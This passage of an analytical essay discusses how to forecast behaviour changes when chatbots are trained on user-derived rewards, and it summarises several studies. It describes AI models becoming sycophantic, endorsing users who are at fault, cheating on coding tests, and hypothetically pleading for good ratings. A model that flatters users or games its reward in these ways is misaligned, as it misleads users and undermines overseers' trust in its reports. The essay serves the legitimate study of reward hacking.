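Suppose a user holds a mistaken belief. Some of the base model's replies agree with it, and the rest correct it. Let p be the share that agree, A the average of e^(b·s) among agreeing replies, and C the same average among correcting ones. After training, the share that agree is pA/Z, where Z = pA + (1 − p)C. Subtracting p gives

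change in agreement = p(1 − p)(A − C) / Z

Agreement therefore rises if A is larger than C, and falls if it is smaller. Under mild pressure, e^(b·s) is close to 1 + b·s, so the formula simplifies to

change in agreement ≈ b × p(1 − p) × reward gap

where the reward gap is the average score of agreeing replies minus the average score of correcting ones. A provider can measure the gap and p by sampling the base model.

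For example, if the base model agrees 30 percent of the time and an agreeing reply always scores 0.5 points more than a correcting one, the approximation at b = 1 predicts a rise of 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 10 percentage points. The exact formula gives a rise from 30 to 41 percent. If the base model agreed only 1 percent of the time, the same reward gap would raise that to only 1.6 percent. A base model that gives the right answer a high probability is therefore fairly well protected from a biased reward under mild optimization pressure.

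The gap in reward between agreeing and correcting replies comes from raters' comparisons. As reward models are usually fitted, a gap of 0.5 means that raters prefer the agreeing reply about 62 percent of the time. But the average gap can be negative even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten agreeing replies win 60 percent of their comparisons with correcting ones, and the remaining tenth are so bad that they win only 1 percent. Agreement then wins 54 percent of comparisons overall, but the average gap is slightly negative because the bad replies score so far below the correcting ones. The provider should therefore measure the gap in scores, not the share of comparisons that agreement wins.

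Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias toward agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the message also rates the reply, since that person is likely to believe any mistake in the message. They haven't tested this. If they are right, wellbeing measures are especially prone to this bias, because hearts, mood ratings and follow-up surveys all come from the user.

Under strong pressure, the average gap can predict the wrong direction of change. In a variation on one of the paper's examples, every correcting reply scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing replies score 0 and the tenth, an especially charming piece of flattery, scores 3. Agreeing replies average 0.3, so the gap predicts a shift toward correction. The table compares this case with the steady gap of 0.5, with both starting at 30 percent agreement.

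| Pressure (b) | Agreement with a steady gap of 0.5 | Agreement with rare, high-scoring flattery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35% | 26% |
| 1 | 41% | 31% |
| 2 | 54% | 71% |
| 4 | 76% | 99% |

In the last column, agreement first falls, as predicted from the gap, then rises past its starting level at b = 0.93, when the trained model is only 0.26 nats from the base model. A provider could predict this reversal by computing A and C at several values of b, if its sample included enough of the charming replies.

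A similar formula applies to best-of-n. If u is again a reply's position in the base model's ranking, best-of-n changes any behavior by n times the covariance between that behavior and uⁿ⁻¹. This formula is exact, whereas the one for training assumes that training reaches its ideal solution. Without training anything, the provider can draw a few hundred replies to each message and calculate what best-of-16 would select.

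Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. They then ran best-of-n sampling with a different model. As n grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on those where correction had.

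This is good evidence that the sign of the gap carries over from one model's replies to another's. It is weaker evidence about agreement itself, because the two sets of replies came from different instructions and may also have differed in tone. The test also used questions with known answers, so it doesn't cover questions like whether to leave a marriage.

A provider that knows the gap can try to cancel it. Shapira and colleagues prove that the smallest sufficient correction subtracts (1/b)·log(A/C) from the score of each agreeing reply whenever A exceeds C. In the steady example, this penalty is 0.5. But to apply it, a provider needs a detector for unwarranted agreement, and training could exploit that detector's mistakes.

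### Applying the formula to goodbyes

In Meta's data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. The formula therefore predicts that training on hearts will produce more goodbyes, which is what happened.

However, the formula compares replies to the same message, while the doubling comes from comparing messages across all conversations, including satisfied users' last messages. Suppose 1 percent of messages are users signing off, and the base model says "bye" in 72 percent of its replies to them and nowhere else. Its overall rate is then 0.72 percent, as in Meta's baseline, and reweighting its replies could not raise this above 1 percent. But the rate reached 2.8 percent, and the chatbot sent farewells to people who had just greeted it. To foresee this, Meta would have had to sample many replies to greetings and mid-conversation messages, and check whether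 farewells scored higher there too.

### Training on users who privately want validation

So far the reward has been a single function, but users want different things, and a chatbot often can't tell who wants what. In their theory of hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues predict that a model trained on such users' preferences optimizes an average over the kinds of user. This average is a Borda count, which ranks a reply by how often users would prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative.

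Suppose users who want validation score an endorsing reply 2 points above a critical one, and everyone else scores them equally. If a quarter of users want validation, the average gap is 0.5, and if half do, it is 1. Under mild optimization pressure, doubling the share of these users should roughly double the drift toward endorsement. The theory doesn't predict what form the drift will take. The model might stop distinguishing people who are at fault from people who aren't, or it might still distinguish them but endorse both more readily.

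Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, using the simulated users and mood reward from RLVER. By default, 24.6 percent of those users have the hidden goal of being told they did nothing wrong. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on versions of this population in which the share was 0, 12, 24.6 or 50 percent. They tested it on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and the community decides whether they were at fault. The community had found half of these posters at fault. Two language models judged whether each reply told the poster they weren't in the wrong without naming any fault of theirs. When two human annotators agreed on a reply, the judges matched them at least 96 percent of the time.

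The base model endorsed 34 percent of the at-fault posters. After training without validation-seekers, the rate was 34 to 36 percent. For every 10 percentage points that validation-seekers' share of the population increased, endorsement rose by 3.1 points according to one judge and 4.4 according to another. The effect was smaller with a third, more lenient judge.

The models trained with more validation-seekers also diverged further from the base model, which could have caused the effect, so the researchers compared models at the same KL divergence. The effect remained, and the models trained without validation-seekers never moved by more than 3 points at any divergence. The effect also remained when the researchers replaced the mood reward with a rating of the whole dialogue by a model that wasn't shown the user's goal. The dialogue included the user's reactions, though, so the hidden preference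 could still affect the rating indirectly.

Asking for honesty gave no measurable protection. When posters asked to be told directly if they were in the wrong, endorsement of those at fault rose by 11 points, compared with 13 for posters who made no request, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. These figures average the six models trained on 24.6 or 50 percent validation-seekers. This is worrying for a wellbeing objective, because other people's wish for comfort raised endorsement even of people who had asked for criticism.

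The models also endorsed more of the posters who were not at fault, up from 61 percent to between 67 and 78 percent in the runs with the default mix. Zhang and colleagues used signal-detection theory to measure separately how well the models distinguished posters who were at fault from those who were not, and how readily they endorsed posters in either group. The models distinguished the two groups as well as before or slightly better, but their threshold for endorsement fell.

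The reward-gap formula gives a simple explanation. If endorsing replies score 0.5 points higher regardless of who is at fault, training at b = 1 multiplies every poster's odds of endorsement by e^0.5, or 1.65. This would raise endorsement from 34 to 46 percent in the at-fault group and from 61 to 72 percent in the other group, close to what the study found. I chose 0.5 after seeing the results, so the match shows that the explanation is plausible but doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the size of the effect.

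Before training, a provider can check whether to expect a lower threshold for everyone or special treatment for some by training a small classifier to guess users' goals from their messages or stored memories. If the classifier succeeds, the chatbot can probably learn to target people too. In this study, the opening message predicted a user's goal with a balanced accuracy of only 63 percent, where 50 is chance. When the researchers stated the goal during training, the model targeted validation-seekers instead of lowering its threshold for everyone.

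Standard benchmarks did not detect the change. Scores on a common sycophancy test stayed within about 4 points of the base model's, and scores on a test of emotional intelligence showed no clear pattern as the share changed. A measure of emotional validation didn't rise either, because it also counts warm replies that tell the poster they were at fault. A provider would have had to test replies to at-fault and not-at-fault users separately to see the problem.

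Zhang and colleagues also tested published models that other teams had trained for empathy. When at-fault posters asked for honesty, five of the six usable models endorsed them more often than their base models did. In one, the rate rose from 30 to 64 percent. But the researchers had registered a prediction that two particular models would show the effect, and only one clearly did. These models also differ from their base models in many ways besides the user mix, so the controlled experiment is much better evidence about the cause. Neither that experiment nor the earlier ones with simulated users can show how many real people reward validation in this way.

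### How accurate forecasts have been so far

In 2026 several teams made such forecasts and compared them with the results of training. In the paper on reward-model edits, Wang and colleagues built eight reward models that valued headers, lists and other features more or less than the original did. They fixed their forecasts, then used each reward model to continue training six versions of a small chatbot. To make the forecasts, they calculated each feature's covariance with the change in reward across replies to the same prompt. This is Shapira and colleagues' formula with the change in reward in place of the reward.

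Following a rule set in advance, the researchers excluded two of the eight reward models because many replies ran to the maximum length. For the other six, the covariance forecast predicted the right direction in all 20 cases where it was consistent across chatbots, and it explained 82 percent of the variation in how much features changed. A forecast based on deletion tests alone explained only 50 percent, mainly because it missed changes in length. For three existing reward models trained on more data or a different base, the covariance forecast was right in all seven consistent cases and explained 66 percent. These results are impressive, but they leave out the two cases where training went most visibly wrong.

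The researchers also tried to predict the gap between the training reward and the scores from stronger reward models, which is closer to what Goodhart's law describes. Their predicted ranking of the six edits by effect on this gap had a correlation of 0.94 with the actual ranking after 20 to 30 steps, but −0.77 by steps 160 to 200. The edits that looked best early tended to look worst later, so a short trial run would have misled the researchers too. The ranking of the three existing reward models didn't reverse.

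In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) forecast when a coding model would start cheating on its tests in at least half of its attempts. Their simulator learned from 10 training runs of a small model and predicted the timing for a larger model under eight new training setups. Its typical error was 11.3 percent, and its ranking of the setups correlated with the real one at 0.85. Estimates from five actual runs of each setup had an error of 23.5 percent. The researchers also used the simulator to choose the order of training problems, which nearly doubled the number of steps before cheating set in.

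Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies an equation from population genetics to the training of a large open-weight model. If a behavior appears in a share π of attempts and earns more reward than the alternatives, its log-odds grow at a rate proportional to that advantage times π(1 − π). A version of the equation for the reward itself, with a learning constant fitted on a single run, predicted gains across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.46 for the best score the model could already reach by repeated sampling. The behavior equation also predicted whether particular faults would grow or shrink under different rewards, though Reflection doesn't report how many of these predictions were right or wrong.

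By this equation, a behavior that starts at 1 percent takes about eight times as long to reach half of all attempts as one that starts at 10 percent with the same advantage. Deng and colleagues found that the starting rate alone predicts the timing poorly, because cheating took longer to become dominant in some models that cheated more at first. The order of problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem also affected the timing. A provider therefore can't approve a wellbeing objective just because the behavior it fears is rare in the base model.

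All three forecasts require someone to name the behavior and detect it automatically. That is easy for bullet points and rewritten test code, but much harder for a reply that leaves a user a little more dependent on the chatbot.

### What resists prediction

These methods predict a chatbot's behavior but not how that behavior affects users' wellbeing. If a provider knew users' wellbeing after each reply, it could replace agreement with wellbeing in the formula and predict how wellbeing would change. Providers don't know this, but they can use the predictions to decide which behaviors to study. For example, if the formula predicts more goodbyes and fewer follow-up questions, a provider can test the effects of both changes in a randomized experiment.

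Even then, a provider may not know when a behavior stops helping, because the base model's replies may contain almost no evidence of that point, as in the earlier example of validating remarks. Wang and colleagues suggest recalculating the forecast during training. When they did so after some of their edits, the incentive had doubled in one case and changed direction in another. A provider can learn from this that the reward is pushing the model in a new direction, but not whether users still benefit.

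The size of an effect is also hard to predict. In two of Zhang and colleagues' runs with 24.6 percent validation-seekers, endorsement of at-fault posters who asked for honesty rose by 13 and 6 points. In two runs with 50 percent, it rose by 11 and 21. Chance differences between runs were about as large as the effect of doubling the share. The effect of penalizing endorsement also varied from run to run, and in one run the penalty made the problem worse for some users. A provider that relies on a forecast of an effect's size should therefore plan for several training runs.

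Behavior can also spread beyond the conversations in which training rewarded it. Reflection trained its model to ask questions when a simulated customer left out information, then noticed the model asking unnecessary questions in other conversations. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), models learned to choose option A on mathematics tests because of a pattern in the training questions, and kept choosing it after the pattern was gone. The base models hadn't shown this bias, so auditing their habits would not have predicted it. Checking which answers earned reward in the training data probably would have.

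Strategies that the base model almost never uses are the hardest to foresee. Suppose one reply in a million pleads with the user for a good rating. A provider that samples 64 replies to each of 1,000 messages has a 6 percent chance of seeing one. Reflection generated more than 100 million attempts while training Beam. At that scale, a model would try the strategy about 100 times, and training could make it common if it earned a high reward.

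The provider can partly make up for this by generating the rare replies itself. For each way a reply could raise the score without improving wellbeing, it can instruct a model to produce examples, as Shapira and colleagues did with agreement, and check how the reward model scores them. If pleading scores well, the provider knows that training will favor it once the chatbot produces it, but not how soon that will happen. The test will still miss strategies that nobody has thought of. According to Reflection's report, only fresh human labels on the trained model's own replies can reliably show when its reward has diverged from people's preferences.
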